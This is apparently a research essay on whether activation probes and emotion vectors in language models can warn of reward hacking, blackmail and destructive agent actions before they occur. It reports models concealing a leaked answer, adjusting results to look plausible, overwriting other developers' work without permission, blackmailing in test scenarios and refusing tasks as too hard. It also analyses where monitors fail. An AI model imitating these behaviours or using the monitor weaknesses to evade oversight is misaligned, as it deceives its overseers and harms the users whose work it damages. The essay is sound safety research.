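Suppose a vector jumps from 0 to 1 at the exact token where a model commits to a hack, so the true lead is zero. With a trailing window, the smoothed curve starts to rise at that token and reaches 0.5 half a window later. An alarm set at 0.5 would be 250 tokens late with the shorter window and 1,000 tokens late with the longer one. With a centred window, the curve starts to rise half a window before the jump, so the chart would show a false lead of up to 250 or 1,000 tokens. Even a false lead of 250 tokens is longer than the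 median warning from De Negri and colleagues' trained probes on any of their models.

Smoothing also flattens short spikes. A spike of height h that lasts k tokens adds at most hk/w to the average over a window of w tokens. A spike of five standard deviations lasting 20 tokens would add at most 0.2 standard deviations to the 500-token average and 0.05 to the 2,000-token one, too little to notice. Smoothing can also make brief spikes that become more frequent look like a gradual climb. The slow build of "desperate" over the 847 attempts could come from the model remarking more and more often on how badly things were going, so the smooth curve is poor evidence of a lasting state.

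A shift of 1,000 tokens hardly affects the broad order of events in the broken-tool run, because the transcript is more than 100,000 tokens long. The order is less certain in the inequality run. Establishing whether the "desperate" signal fell before or after the model committed to the trivial proof would require the unsmoothed readings around that token.

### Signals that arrive with the mistake

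During training, Claude Mythos Preview occasionally meant to write one word or number and wrote another, noticed the mistake, and then repeated it several times with growing anger or distress. Anthropic calls this answer thrashing and estimates that it occurs in about 0.01% of transcripts, around 70% less often than in Claude Opus 4.6. The model usually recovers, but sometimes it gives up and returns an empty answer.

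Anthropic averaged emotion vector readings over 40 examples. Vectors for negative emotions, particularly "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged", spiked when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed, and returned to normal when it recovered. "Safe", "content" and "calm" did the opposite. An alarm based on any of these vectors would have gone off at the first wrong answer, not before. Averaging can blur early signals whose timing varies between examples, but a consistent early rise should have shown up.

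Thrashing is a slip, which Anthropic now attributes partly to memorised sequences, so there may be nothing to detect before it happens. A hack that the model reaches after long deliberation could still be preceded by a detectable signal. But the result shows that a strong negative reading can be a reaction to something that has already gone wrong. That is also the simplest explanation for a rise after each failed test.

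Some cheating has no build-up because it begins by accident. In one coding session, an early version of the model had instructions not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it wrote an overly broad search, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted that answer without mentioning the leak, and widened its confidence interval to make the result look "tight but not implausibly tight".

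Anthropic examined this session with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, each ideally matching one concept. No worrying feature was active when the model wrote the search. Features for cheating and for having privileged information activated strongly once the answer appeared. No monitor could have warned of the leak, but one that reacted to those features could have held back the submission. Anthropic doesn't mention desperation in its account, and the model had not been failing at the task in any obvious way.

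### Distress as a sign of a broken task

Anthropic used the same kind of feature to find badly framed training tasks through negative affect. It chose features for concepts that included reward hacking, deception and distress, and periodically sampled transcripts from training. It flagged a transcript if any feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. A pipeline built on Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. Researchers reviewed the most concerning groups.

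In one flagged episode, the model had to delete files as part of a code change, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. While it was considering this workaround, a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" activated. The solution was valid, but Anthropic was concerned that training on it could teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as moral ones.

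This pipeline works even if the signal gives no advance warning. The highest activation in a transcript counts the same whether it comes before the misbehaviour, during it or in a later apology. The pipeline can also tolerate many false alarms, because another model sorts them before anyone reads them. If 50 features each independently flagged 1% of ordinary transcripts, about 40% of those transcripts would get at least one flag, so a live monitor that paused the agent at every flag would be unusable.

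Reading the transcripts can identify some of the same tasks. Anthropic used language models to judge the tone of transcripts and found negative affect in 3.6% of training environments. The main causes were repeated task failure, sometimes in broken environments, and reasoning that went in circles. This monitoring missed a problem that several users inside the company reported, in which the model declared a task too difficult and refused to continue.

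### Positive emotion before destructive actions

The result that counts most against a monitor of negative emotion involves a different kind of misbehaviour. Anthropic collected internal coding sessions in which Claude Mythos Preview had, without permission, taken actions that were hard to reverse, such as deleting files or overwriting another developer's work. The researchers cut each transcript off just before the action and had an earlier version of the model continue it repeatedly, with and without steering.

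Adding the vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model less likely to stop and think and more likely to take the destructive action. Adding vectors for negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia, had the opposite effect, as did vectors for traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious". Anthropic suggests that negative emotion here makes the model stop and consider the risk, somewhat as rumination does in people, while positive emotion pushes it to act at once.

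The same pattern appeared without steering. Anthropic compared the turns just before a destructive action with the turns just before the model stopped to think in otherwise similar transcripts. On average, positive vectors were higher and negative vectors lower before the destructive actions. Anthropic plots these differences with 95% confidence intervals but doesn't give their size in the text.

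This comparison is a better test of early warning than either of the long transcripts, because the readings come from an unsteered model before it acts and are compared with a matched alternative. On these sessions, a monitor that averaged the negative vectors would probably do worse than guessing, because its score tends to be lower before harmful acts. However, the harmless alternative was always a pause for thought, so the positive readings may indicate that the model is about to act, whether or not the act is harmful.

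Steering with "calm" had reduced reward hacking in Claude Sonnet 4.5. That result may differ from the one in the coding sessions because the Sonnet experiments had no honest solution, while in the coding sessions the model met an obstacle it could push through. The models and tests also differ, so nobody can yet tell which difference matters.

An operator could set an alarm at both ends of the valence scale, but it would sound much more often than an alarm for negative readings alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a later model, rates the tone of ordinary sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. About 1.4% were negative and 22.6% were mildly positive, nearly always because a task had succeeded. If the vectors matched the tone of the text, an alarm for both would sound about 17 times as often as one for negative sessions alone. A higher threshold for positive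 readings would reduce the number of alarms but would miss more of the destructive actions.

A strong reading can also mean less risk than a moderate one. In a session where Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials, Anthropic amplified a feature for "unsafe and risky code". This made the search less likely because the model more often stopped and refused. Suppressing the feature also made the search less likely, but because the idea didn't come up. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased misbehaviour and stronger amplification reduced it. The ten emotion vectors most similar to this feature were all negative and high in arousal, but even the closest had a cosine similarity of only 0.13. Perhaps a weak signal makes the model more likely to consider misbehaving, while a strong one makes it more likely to object. If so, an alarm with a single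 threshold would go off in the runs where the model was most likely to refuse.

### Emotion probes in later models

Anthropic has kept using such signals to search training transcripts. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, it found cases of answer thrashing through features related to distress, and reward hacking through features related to cheating and to awareness of being tested. One of the hacks was a solution built around a narrow test case. These results are what one would expect if distress indicates that a model is struggling and more specific signals indicate that it is cheating. Distress may still have risen before the hacks, since Anthropic reports only which features led it to each behaviour, not how active the other features were at the time.

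The text of 22% of Opus 4.8's training episodes was frustrated in tone, compared with 18% for Opus 4.7. An alarm triggered by this tone would have gone off in about a fifth of episodes.

Anthropic ran probes on every transcript during most of Claude Mythos 5's post-training. A "feeling bored" probe unexpectedly flagged a reward hack in which the model found the finished solution to a coding task in the project's history, used it, and left this out of its report to the user. Boredom is low in arousal, almost the opposite of desperation, so a monitor built to detect desperation might well have missed this run. But with so many transcripts and probes, some hack was likely to score highly on some emotion by chance, and Anthropic doesn't report how often boredom accompanied hacking or when in the run the reading rose.

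The same probes also raised other flags. "Feeling resigned" flagged a long programming session that the model wound down without mentioning tiredness, although a separate tool that turns activations into words repeatedly described fatigue. Someone reading only the text would miss this kind of case. "Feeling anxious" flagged a conversation in which a furious user swore at the model over drafting errors, where a warning of hacking would have been a false alarm.

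The probes may be more dependable for comparing groups of runs, because an average over many runs can reveal a change even if the reading from any one run is too noisy to act on. Early prototypes of one safeguard for Mythos 5 disrupted its reasoning and caused apparent distress similar to answer thrashing. Anthropic tracked this with distress probes and signs in the text, and found no increase in the version it launched.

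Baseline probe readings also shift for reasons unrelated to cheating. In *Fable and Mythos*, thezvi reports that Mythos 5's probes showed more joy and less fear when a question came with an introduction from Anthropic's model welfare team. In the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reports that tasks that models preferred produced higher arousal readings just before the reply, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.43 across four models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, "alarmed" was among the emotions most strongly linked to preferred tasks. A warning threshold would have to account for the task and the wording of the prompt, or these would partly determine when it was crossed.

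The finding most relevant to timing comes from a method that doesn't use emotion vectors. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, researchers used a tool that translates activations into short descriptions. They applied it mostly to transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, from an early version of the model. In one recurring pattern, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, while the descriptions suggested that it had decided before the reasoning began. If reward hacking sometimes works the same way, a signal in the activations could appear before the model first mentions the hack. However, such descriptions can contain invented details, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the pattern occurred or how far ahead the decision came.

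## Pressure and valence experiments on open-weight models

Outsiders can't inspect the activations of Anthropic's models, but anyone can read and change those of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. If desperation is a general cause of reward hacking, other models should also cheat more when they are under pressure or when researchers steer them by adding a negative emotion to their activations. The experiments on pressure are now fairly large, but steering experiments that measure cheating are harder to find and much smaller.

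### Repeated failure and threats of shutdown

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested five models on 20 short Python tasks, with predictions registered in advance. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The palindrome function, for example, had to ignore case and punctuation, but one test passed only if the function rejected a famous palindrome because of its case and punctuation. A model could pass every test only by editing the test file, which the instructions forbade, or by writing code that broke the specification. Each model attempted each task under no added pressure, under repeated failure and criticism, and under a threat of shutdown. Half of the 600 runs included a note that a human auditor would review every file change.

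Cheating depended far more on the model than on the pressure. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 65% of runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 86%. Pressure multiplied the odds of cheating by 1.76, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.01 to 3.07, and the effect was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing several hypotheses.

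The pooled figure hides a difference between repeated failure and the shutdown threat that matters for a desperation monitor. Among the three models that cheated, repeated failure raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while the shutdown threat left it almost unchanged at 67%. Ozer and Nti made this comparison after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested again on new data. The difference is consistent with the Claude transcripts, in which the "desperate" reading rose as attempts failed, but not with the idea that any alarming text makes a model cheat.

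Threats changed what some models said. In a separate set of written dilemmas, DeepSeek, when asked to imagine that it had human impulses, chose the shortcut 25% of the time without pressure and 65% of the time under a threat of shutdown. If threats add fear to a transcript without changing the agent's actions, an emotion vector that responds to the fear will raise false alarms.

Gemini 3.6 Flash, which the researchers added later, cheated in all 120 of its runs, so pressure could not raise its cheating rate. Clear instructions had a larger effect than either kind of pressure. When told that the specification took priority over a conflicting test, none of seven models cheated in 280 runs.

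Other experiments suggest that obstacles matter more than stressful language. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) found that pressure changed behaviour in different directions, while permanent failure of an agent's normal tool made it more likely to take a risky path outside its permissions. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, stressful prompts had little effect, but harder puzzles led most of the five models to cheat more. Failure may not identify which runs will cheat, however. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that the number of consecutive failed tests was barely better than chance at separating 55 cheats by Claude 5.5 models from 305 other runs (AUC 0.517).

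### Stress or permission to cheat

Students on an AI safety course at Harvard varied the difficulty and stakes of a single task, sorting a list in Python within a time limit. They used four time limits, two of which were impossible to meet without cheating. They combined these with three levels of threat (none, restricted autonomy, or shutdown and replacement), with or without a ban on editing the tests. Four models each attempted all 24 combinations once.

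No model cheated when the limit was feasible. In the 12 runs with an impossible limit, GPT-5-mini cheated every time, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated ten times each, and Llama 4 Maverick, the only open-weight model, cheated twice. Threats tended to raise the counts for every model except GPT-5-mini, whose count was already at the maximum.

The students then rewrote the prompts in a plainer tone. Claude's total fell from 10 hacks to 1 and GPT-5-mini's from 12 to 8, while Gemini's stayed at 10 and Llama's rose from 2 to 5. The second round had 36 runs per model because it added a stricter ban on cheating. The wording seems to have strongly affected Claude's behavior. But the rewrite also removed advice to be creative and consider every option, so Claude may have cheated less because the prompt no longer encouraged it, rather than because the stakes seemed lower.

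The same problem affects *Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026), which did record activations. The study gave Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small model, four coding tasks with impossible constraints, such as adding up a list of any length in constant time. After its first attempt, the model received the test results in one of eight emotional framings, then a closing prompt asking for a final answer. Each combination of task and framing was run with five random seeds, for a total of 160 conversations, or 20 per framing.

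Usman scored the final replies mainly by keywords, counting "impossible" and "cannot" as signs of honesty and "shortcut" and "hardcode" as signs of cheating. He also ran the code on tests the model had seen and on hidden tests.

| Framing | Honest words | Shortcut words | Passed all visible tests but not all hidden ones | Passed all hidden tests | Distance of activations from calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
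| Calm | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Curiosity | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34.8 |
| Encouragement | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 24.6 |
| Shame | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 24.3 |
| Approval | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 39.2 |
| Threat | 2 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 27.8 |
| Urgency | 3 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 41.0 |
| Pressure | 0 | 11 | 3 | 5 | 24.1 |

The "pressure" framing stands out, but its message told the model that a narrow shortcut was acceptable. It also contained several of the phrases counted as signs of cheating, so a model that repeated the message would be scored as cheating. The calm message stated that no honest general solution existed and contained some of the phrases counted as signs of honesty. Shame and threat, which are arguably more distressing but don't openly permit a shortcut, produced few or no shortcut words. Usman concludes that explicit permission is a stronger trigger than general stress.

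Passing the hidden tests may be a better sign of rule-breaking. A program that works on inputs the model has never seen has probably ignored the constraint, since no general solution can satisfy it, though Usman does not count this as a hack. Programs passed the hidden tests in 38 of 100 runs under the five stressful framings, compared with 6 of 60 under calm, curiosity and encouragement. The difference could come from stress, or from the fact that the three gentler messages also told the model that the task was impossible or that honesty was the right choice.

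A separate rerun compared only the calm and pressure framings, with 20 conversations per framing on each of two models. Under pressure, the 2B model's replies with honest words fell from 15 to 2, and those with shortcut words rose from 1 to 7. The 0.8B model shifted in the same way. Neither model produced the clearest sign of cheating, which is code that passes all the visible tests but fails hidden ones, so the rerun reproduced only the change in language.

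### Small steering tests with conflicting signs

For each framing, Usman averaged the activations at the last token of each reply and subtracted the calm average. The distance in the table is the length of the resulting vector. It was smallest for pressure, which produced the most shortcut words, and larger for curiosity than for threat. A monitor that raised an alarm at a large distance from calm would therefore miss pressure, the most important framing to catch. The readings also come after the model has written its answer, so they can't give advance warning.

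The main axis of variation accounted for 59.5% of the differences between the seven other framings. It closely matched a split between negative and positive framings (cosine similarity 0.951). This is weaker evidence for a valence axis than it looks, because Usman built the split from the vectors for five of the same seven framings.

He then steered both models while they answered four questions, each with an honest option and a shortcut. On the 2B model, adding the pressure direction raised the average probability of the shortcut from 51.8% to 58.7%, and steering towards calm lowered it to 44.8%. Both effects reversed on the 0.8B model, where pressure lowered the probability from 15.8% to 11.8% and calm raised it to 27.2%. Four questions are too few to settle whether steering raises or lowers the probability, and choosing a letter is very different from writing a hack. Another limitation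 is that he steered in the final layer, where the model has little left to compute except the next token.

An independent study of Gemma-2-2B also found that steering had opposite effects in different scenarios, but it deserves little weight. The forum LessWrong rejected the author's post under its rule against AI-written work. Steering towards "calm and confident" raised cheating from 26% to 44% in one scenario but lowered it from 46% to 8% in another, with 50 runs in each condition. Two AI judges often disagreed about which runs were cheats. The most useful result for monitoring is that probes reading the model's activations before it replied predicted cheating with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90 within the conditions used for training. They did no better than chance on a condition left out of training, apparently because they had learned to recognise the condition rather than the coming hack.

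Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, steered three open-weight models along valence and arousal, which changed how often the models refused requests and how often they told users what they wanted to hear. The researchers' explanation is that words of refusal and words of compliance have different emotional tones, so steering makes one group more likely and the other less. An emotion vector could likewise consistently raise or lower the rate of cheating by favouring certain words, without playing any part in how a model normally decides to cheat.

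### An emotional signal that leaves no words

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) ran an experiment whose result is hard to explain by vocabulary. For each of seven open-weight models, they built a valence vector from short first-person passages about positive states, such as relief and serenity, and negative ones, such as distress and dread. The model then visited two imaginary zones with meaningless names, six times each, and wrote a few sentences about every visit. They steered it with the vector during its visits to one zone, then switched the steering off and asked it to choose which zone to continue in.

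Steering also changed what the model wrote, so it might simply have preferred the zone with the more pleasant descriptions. To separate the two effects, Berg and Kaiser used the model's key-value cache of stored intermediate results. They measured the preference for the steered zone S over the unsteered zone U as:

m = log p(S) − log p(U)

Here p(S) and p(U) are the probabilities the model assigns to the two names. The researchers calculated m with the original cache, and again with a cache rebuilt from the same words without steering. With the rebuilt cache, steering could affect the choice only through the words. The difference between the two values of m therefore measured the influence of steering that was not visible in the text.

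In a stricter version, the model wrote all its descriptions without steering. The researchers applied the steering only while the model reprocessed the passages about one zone, and calculated:

Δm = m(steered cache) − m(unsteered cache)

The text was now identical at every dose. In OLMo-2-32B, Δm rose steadily as the dose went from negative to positive, while random directions of the same strength had much smaller effects, centred near zero. When the model was asked which zone it would rather avoid, the effect changed sign, as expected if the signal carries valence. Five of the seven models showed a robust effect, but Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B did not.

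This is good evidence that a valence signal can influence a decision without leaving any trace in the text. A monitor that reads activations would be most useful in such cases. The experiment also shows that the signal can outlast the steering, which was off when the model chose. Sofroniew and colleagues had suggested the cache as one place where a lasting emotional state might go undetected in Claude. But Berg and Kaiser put the signal there themselves, so their experiment doesn't show whether an agent's own failures leave a similar signal, or whether a probe on the current token could detect one.

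It is also unclear whether such a trace would lead to cheating. The models tended to avoid whatever the negative signal was attached to, but an agent can escape a failing task by cheating or by admitting failure. In another test, OLMo-2-32B had an honest way out, a tool that cancelled the steering. It called the tool on about 35% of turns under the strongest negative steering, compared with 4% to 5% under positive steering and 7% under random directions.

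The signal was not specific to the model's own visits either. In the three models tested, steered passages about visits by someone called Maya shifted the model's own choice about as much as steered passages about its own visits did. A monitor would therefore have trouble telling whether the signal concerned the model or someone else, as with the begging executive in Claude's blackmail test.

### Which layers to read

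A monitor has to read particular layers, and the best ones differ between models. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the 171 emotion vectors in two small open-weight models. In Gemma-4-E4B, the vectors' main axis matched human ratings of valence best at layer 16 of 42 and less well after that. In Apertus-8B, the axis matched the ratings almost not at all in the first half of the network, but strongly from about layer 21 of 32. Sofroniew and colleagues read Claude's activations about two-thirds of the way through the network, a depth that would suit Apertus-8B better than Gemma-4-E4B.

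*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* found that emotions were easiest to tell apart at layer 20 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 27 of 32 in Mistral-7B. They became slightly harder to tell apart in the final layers. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) took three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, replaced the activations for a neutral message with those for good or bad news, one layer at a time, and measured the change in each model's response. Bad news had its largest effect 14% to 27% of the way through the network, and good news 53% to 66%.

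Venkatesh suggests that early layers respond to distinctive words such as "rejected" and "failed". If so, an early-layer probe for desperation may add little to a keyword search, even though these results might seem to favour an early layer. Hollowell likewise found that most of the emotion geometry in Gemma 2 27B was present before the first layer ran, and that only arousal built up with depth. An operator would do better to test several layers from the middle of the network to about two-thirds of the way through, and keep those that beat a word count on coding runs not used to build the monitor.

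The stories used to build the vectors also matter. With stories written by Apertus-8B, van der Ben and colleagues found correlations with human arousal ratings of at most 0.21 in either model. With stories written by Gemma-4-E4B, they reached 0.45 and 0.41. Desperation differs from gloom mainly in arousal, so a monitor built from stories that capture arousal poorly might confuse the two.

### Whether the sign and size hold across models

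The valence axis carries over well to open-weight models. Its correlation with human ratings peaked at 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B and 0.76 in Apertus-8B, compared with 0.81 in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Berg and Kaiser compared four training stages of OLMo-2-32B and found that the valence direction hardly changed between them. But its effect on choice was small in the base model and grew mainly during preference optimisation, in which a model learns to favour the better of two responses. Two models could therefore have nearly identical emotion vectors that affect their behaviour very differently.

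Researchers have not yet established whether particular emotion vectors raise or lower cheating in models other than Claude. Repeated failure raised cheating in other models, as would be expected if desperation leads to cheating, but no one measured an emotion vector in those runs. Steering toward calm reduced the preference for a shortcut in one size of Qwen and increased it in another. In Qwen3.5-27B, Meek and colleagues found a direction that separates hacking from declining to hack. It corresponds to words such as "trick" and "disguise", with no obvious sign of distress. Distress could still precede a hack, because any distress that also preceded an honest refusal would have cancelled out in the comparison.

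The size of the effect is even harder to compare across models. Steering towards pressure shifted the 2B Qwen model's answers by 7 percentage points, far less than the rise from roughly 5% to 70% reported for Claude, but the tasks differed and steering strengths have no common scale. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), stronger steering turned a model's text from calm to desperate and eventually to nonsense, so a rate measured at one strength is little help in predicting the rate at another. An operator would have to find out whether a high reading on their own model goes with more cheating, less cheating or neither before setting a threshold.

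## Three failed attempts to read misbehaviour before the act

An operator who monitors an emotion vector wants to know what it predicts about the agent's next action. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi studied three kinds of internal signal, each in a different family of open-weight models. They tested whether the signals can identify harmful text or a harmful tool call before the model produces it, or only reflect the prompt, the way the researchers built the comparison, or the course the run is already on. All three signals did well on the usual measures, but none worked as an advance warning.

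### A perfect score and no alarms

The first signal was a direction that separates a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fine-tuned on a narrower set of examples, from its base model with an AUC of 1.000. Fomin and colleagues found that it crossed its alarm threshold in none of 143 contexts just before the model's turn. They also tested prefills, where researchers write the opening of a reply and the model continues it. The direction crossed its threshold in none of the 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe course.

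The prefill result is the more damaging of the two because the model went on to misbehave in all 342 cases. If the cases are independent, the direction's true detection rate at that threshold is below 0.9%, with 95% confidence.

A direction can separate two models perfectly and still be useless for this purpose. Suppose that fine-tuning shifts the model's activations by roughly the same amount b on every text x:

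h_tuned(x) ≈ h_base(x) + b

A probe along b would then identify the fine-tuned model from almost any text. But the shift is the same whether the model is about to behave well or badly, so the probe can't separate good turns from bad ones.

Shifts of this kind do occur. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with those of their originals on the first five tokens of random web text. The average difference revealed the subject of the training. For a model trained on risky financial advice, it pointed to words such as "stocks" and "investments", although the web text was unrelated to finance.

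A threshold can also fail when the text changes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests kept a similar AUC when transferred to later versions of the same model, but a threshold set on one dataset did not work on another. A lower threshold might therefore have caught some of the 342 cases. To find it, an operator would need examples of the model behaving well and badly in the same setting, and a direction that ranks the bad examples higher. The AUC of 1.000 is not evidence of such a ranking, because it comes from ranking models rather than actions.

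Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, traced a similar failure to the design of their own test. They added banners with malicious instructions to screenshots of web pages, and a probe on a Qwen model separated these from clean pages with an AUC of 0.998. But the probe had mostly learned to detect a banner with text on it. It scored equally well when the banner contained gibberish of the same length, and its AUC for ranking malicious banners above gibberish ones was only 0.489, though this estimate is rough because it used just 20 of each.

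### Probes that recognised the domain

In the second case, Fomin and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of unsafe prefills, a sensible place to look for a warning because the model has read the unsafe opening but has not yet written anything itself. The activations identified the prompt's subject area with an AUC of 0.999. The best probe for what the model would do next reached an AUC of 0.801 and was 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome.

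A probe could reach an AUC of 0.801 without detecting any decision. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are three domains of 100 prompts each, and the model continues the unsafe course in 5%, 10% and 60% of cases. A predictor that uses only the domain gives every prompt in a domain the same score, so within each domain it does no better than chance. Its overall AUC would still be 0.83. Always predicting that the model will stop would be right 75% of the time, and predicting by domain would be right 82% of the time, a gain of 7 points. These figures are close to the real ones.

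Training a probe in one domain and testing it in another shows whether it relies on recognising the domain. Fomin and colleagues tried this with six ordered pairs of domains and found no gain from transfer in five. The sixth showed some gain, so the probes may have learned a little that was not tied to a domain. An operator could not rely on that, because real misbehaviour will often occur in situations the probe was not trained on.

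Probes for harmful requests have the same weakness. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), they were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on different data.

Emotion vectors might be expected to avoid this problem, since their construction involves no examples of misbehaviour. The third case tested them directly.

### Identical text gives identical states

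Fomin and colleagues used emotion vectors in Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where the model can commit blackmail through a tool call. The vectors' readings made sense as descriptions of the emotional content. To test whether the readings also predicted the action, the researchers compared two versions of a scenario with identical text up to a certain point (a shared-prefix pair). The model's internal states in the two versions were indistinguishable until the text differed.

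Suppose an email agent faces two versions of a scenario whose first ten messages are identical. The agent learns from the eleventh message that its shutdown will go ahead tonight in the first version, or that the company has called it off in the second. It blackmails an executive only in the first version. Someone hoping for early warning might look for a higher "desperate" reading in that version after the tenth message.

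There can't be one. A language model of this kind computes its activations at each token from that token and the ones before it:

h_t = f(x₁, x₂, …, x_t)

If the first t tokens are the same in both versions, h_t is also the same, apart from tiny rounding differences. For the same reason, researchers can recover a model's earlier states by running the finished transcript through it again. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Therefore I am. I Think* to study when models decide to use a tool.

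The test can expose measurement errors, since any gap between two runs' scores before their texts first differ must come from later text leaking into the score, for example through a centred moving average. It also rules out interpreting charts like those for Claude as evidence of a hidden intention that builds up independently of what the model has read and written, because the scores diverge only as a result of the texts having already diverged.

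Gao concludes more generally that activations, being a fixed function of the text, can't contain information about the next action that is missing from the text. A perfect reader of everything the model has seen could therefore always match a probe. Real text monitors are far from perfect, so a probe may still be faster, cheaper to run or more accurate than any that an operator could build.

But the shared-prefix result is weak evidence against emotion vectors as a warning. The model's states before the first difference between the two versions would have been identical even if the vectors were excellent predictors. Those states could correctly represent a 60% chance of blackmail in both versions, even if only one ended in blackmail. The test also doesn't rule out a useful warning between the eleventh message and the blackmail.

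That stretch is easier to study with many runs of one prompt. The runs begin in the same state and diverge as the model reasons, because it picks its words partly at random. A probe at the end of the prompt must give every run the same score, so its AUC is exactly 0.5. The question is how long before the act the scores begin to distinguish the runs that misbehave from those that don't.

*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a small study on the forum LessWrong, tested whether probes could predict blackmail by Gemma 3 12B, which blackmailed in about two-thirds of runs on one prompt. The author compared 83 runs that ended in blackmail with a matched set that did not. When the model first noticed in its reasoning that it had leverage, no probe could reliably predict whether it would use it. By the end of the reasoning, just before the model acted, the AUC was about 0.74. With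 only about 180 examples, the study could have missed a weak early signal. The later signal comes before the act, but by then a text monitor could also read the model's written reasoning.

Esakkiraja and colleagues found a much earlier signal for an ordinary decision. Their probes predicted with an AUC above 0.9 whether two reasoning models would call a tool, before the models had written a single token. But each prompt in that study presented a different situation, and only some included a suitable tool. A probe could score well just by detecting whether a suitable tool was available, since that largely determines what the model does.

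### Steering with cats and weather

Fomin and colleagues also steered Gemma with the emotion vectors. Steering Claude towards "desperate" had made blackmail more common, and a similar effect in Gemma could suggest that desperation plays a part there too. But the effect of the emotion vectors looked less specific when they compared these vectors with directions learned for unrelated concepts, including cats, weather, sports and geography.

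Most steering studies compare their vector with random directions of the same length. This is an easier test to pass than a comparison with the direction for an unrelated concept, such as cats. A random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is unlikely to match anything the model uses, so it may have little effect on the later layers at low strength and may make the output incoherent at high strength. The model does represent cats, so adding that direction can change what the model does while the text still makes sense. It might reduce blackmail just by drawing the model's attention away from the executive's affair.

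The LessWrong study shows the limits of using random directions as a control. Mild steering towards calm cut Gemma 3 12B's blackmail rate from 67% to 13%, and mild steering towards desperation raised it to 80%. At double the strength, steering towards calm eliminated blackmail and left 73% of the outputs coherent, while four random directions produced only incoherent text. This is good evidence that steering towards calm disrupts the model's output less than steering in a random direction. It doesn't show whether steering towards an unrelated concept, such as "weather", would also have kept the text coherent and changed the blackmail rate. The study also had only 15 to 20 runs per condition and tested no random directions at the milder strength.

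Models differ in how specifically they respond to steering. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered a Qwen model to put verbs into the past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. Llama responded selectively to the direction for its task, but Qwen also responded to several other structured directions of the same size. In the tool-use study, a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the models' decisions, while the proper direction changed up to 79% of them. So a steering effect can pass a control that uses unrelated directions, but researchers have to run that control on each model.

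The opposite effects of "desperate" and "calm" in Claude are somewhat reassuring, but less than they seem, because an unrelated direction might also raise cheating when researchers add it and lower it when they subtract it. Testing whether the emotion vectors have a clearly larger effect than many unrelated ones at the same strength would settle the matter.

Shih and colleagues found another reason to be careful about assuming that a vector that can steer behaviour can also warn of it. They measured how much a model's activations change naturally when it goes from failing at a task to doing it. The vectors that steered well were 77 times as long as this change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, and they had little effect when shrunk to the natural size. A monitor works only with changes of natural size, so a vector that must be many times larger to influence behaviour may not be tracking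 anything that matters in ordinary runs.

Fomin and colleagues report that specificity weakened, not that it disappeared, so I don't read the cats comparison as proof that desperation has no effect of its own in Gemma. But if steering with the "cats" vector also changes the blackmail rate, then a steering effect alone is a poor reason to watch "desperate" for signs of blackmail, since nobody would watch "cats" for them.

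### A checklist for claims of advance warning

Fomin and colleagues turn these failures into a method for testing whether an internal signal precedes an action. Its main demands are that the signal still works in new scenarios and for new actions, and that it is specific to the concept it is named after. Gao and Li and colleagues add requirements on thresholds and comparisons. Together they suggest the following checks:

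1. Name the act and the token at which it begins, and calculate the score only from tokens before that point.
2. Compare runs of one model that end in the act with runs that don't. A comparison between two models, or between two kinds of prompt, answers a different question.
3. Set the threshold on separate runs, then count the alarms that come before the act. Expect the false-alarm rate to move: thresholds that Gao set to flag at most 10% of harmless cases flagged 19% to 20% of new ones.
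4. Report the gain over always guessing the more common outcome, and over a predictor that knows only the type of task.
5. Test on scenarios and actions that played no part in building the monitor.
6. Run a shared-prefix pair. If the scores differ before the text does, there is a mistake in the measurement.
7. Include harmless runs that resemble the harmful ones in length, tone and subject. For a desperation monitor, these would be runs in which the agent fails just as often and then admits it.
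8. Give a text monitor the same transcript up to the same token, and see whether the internal signal adds anything.
9. If steering is part of the argument, compare it with unrelated learned directions of the same strength, check that the text stays coherent, and try changes no larger than those the model makes by itself.

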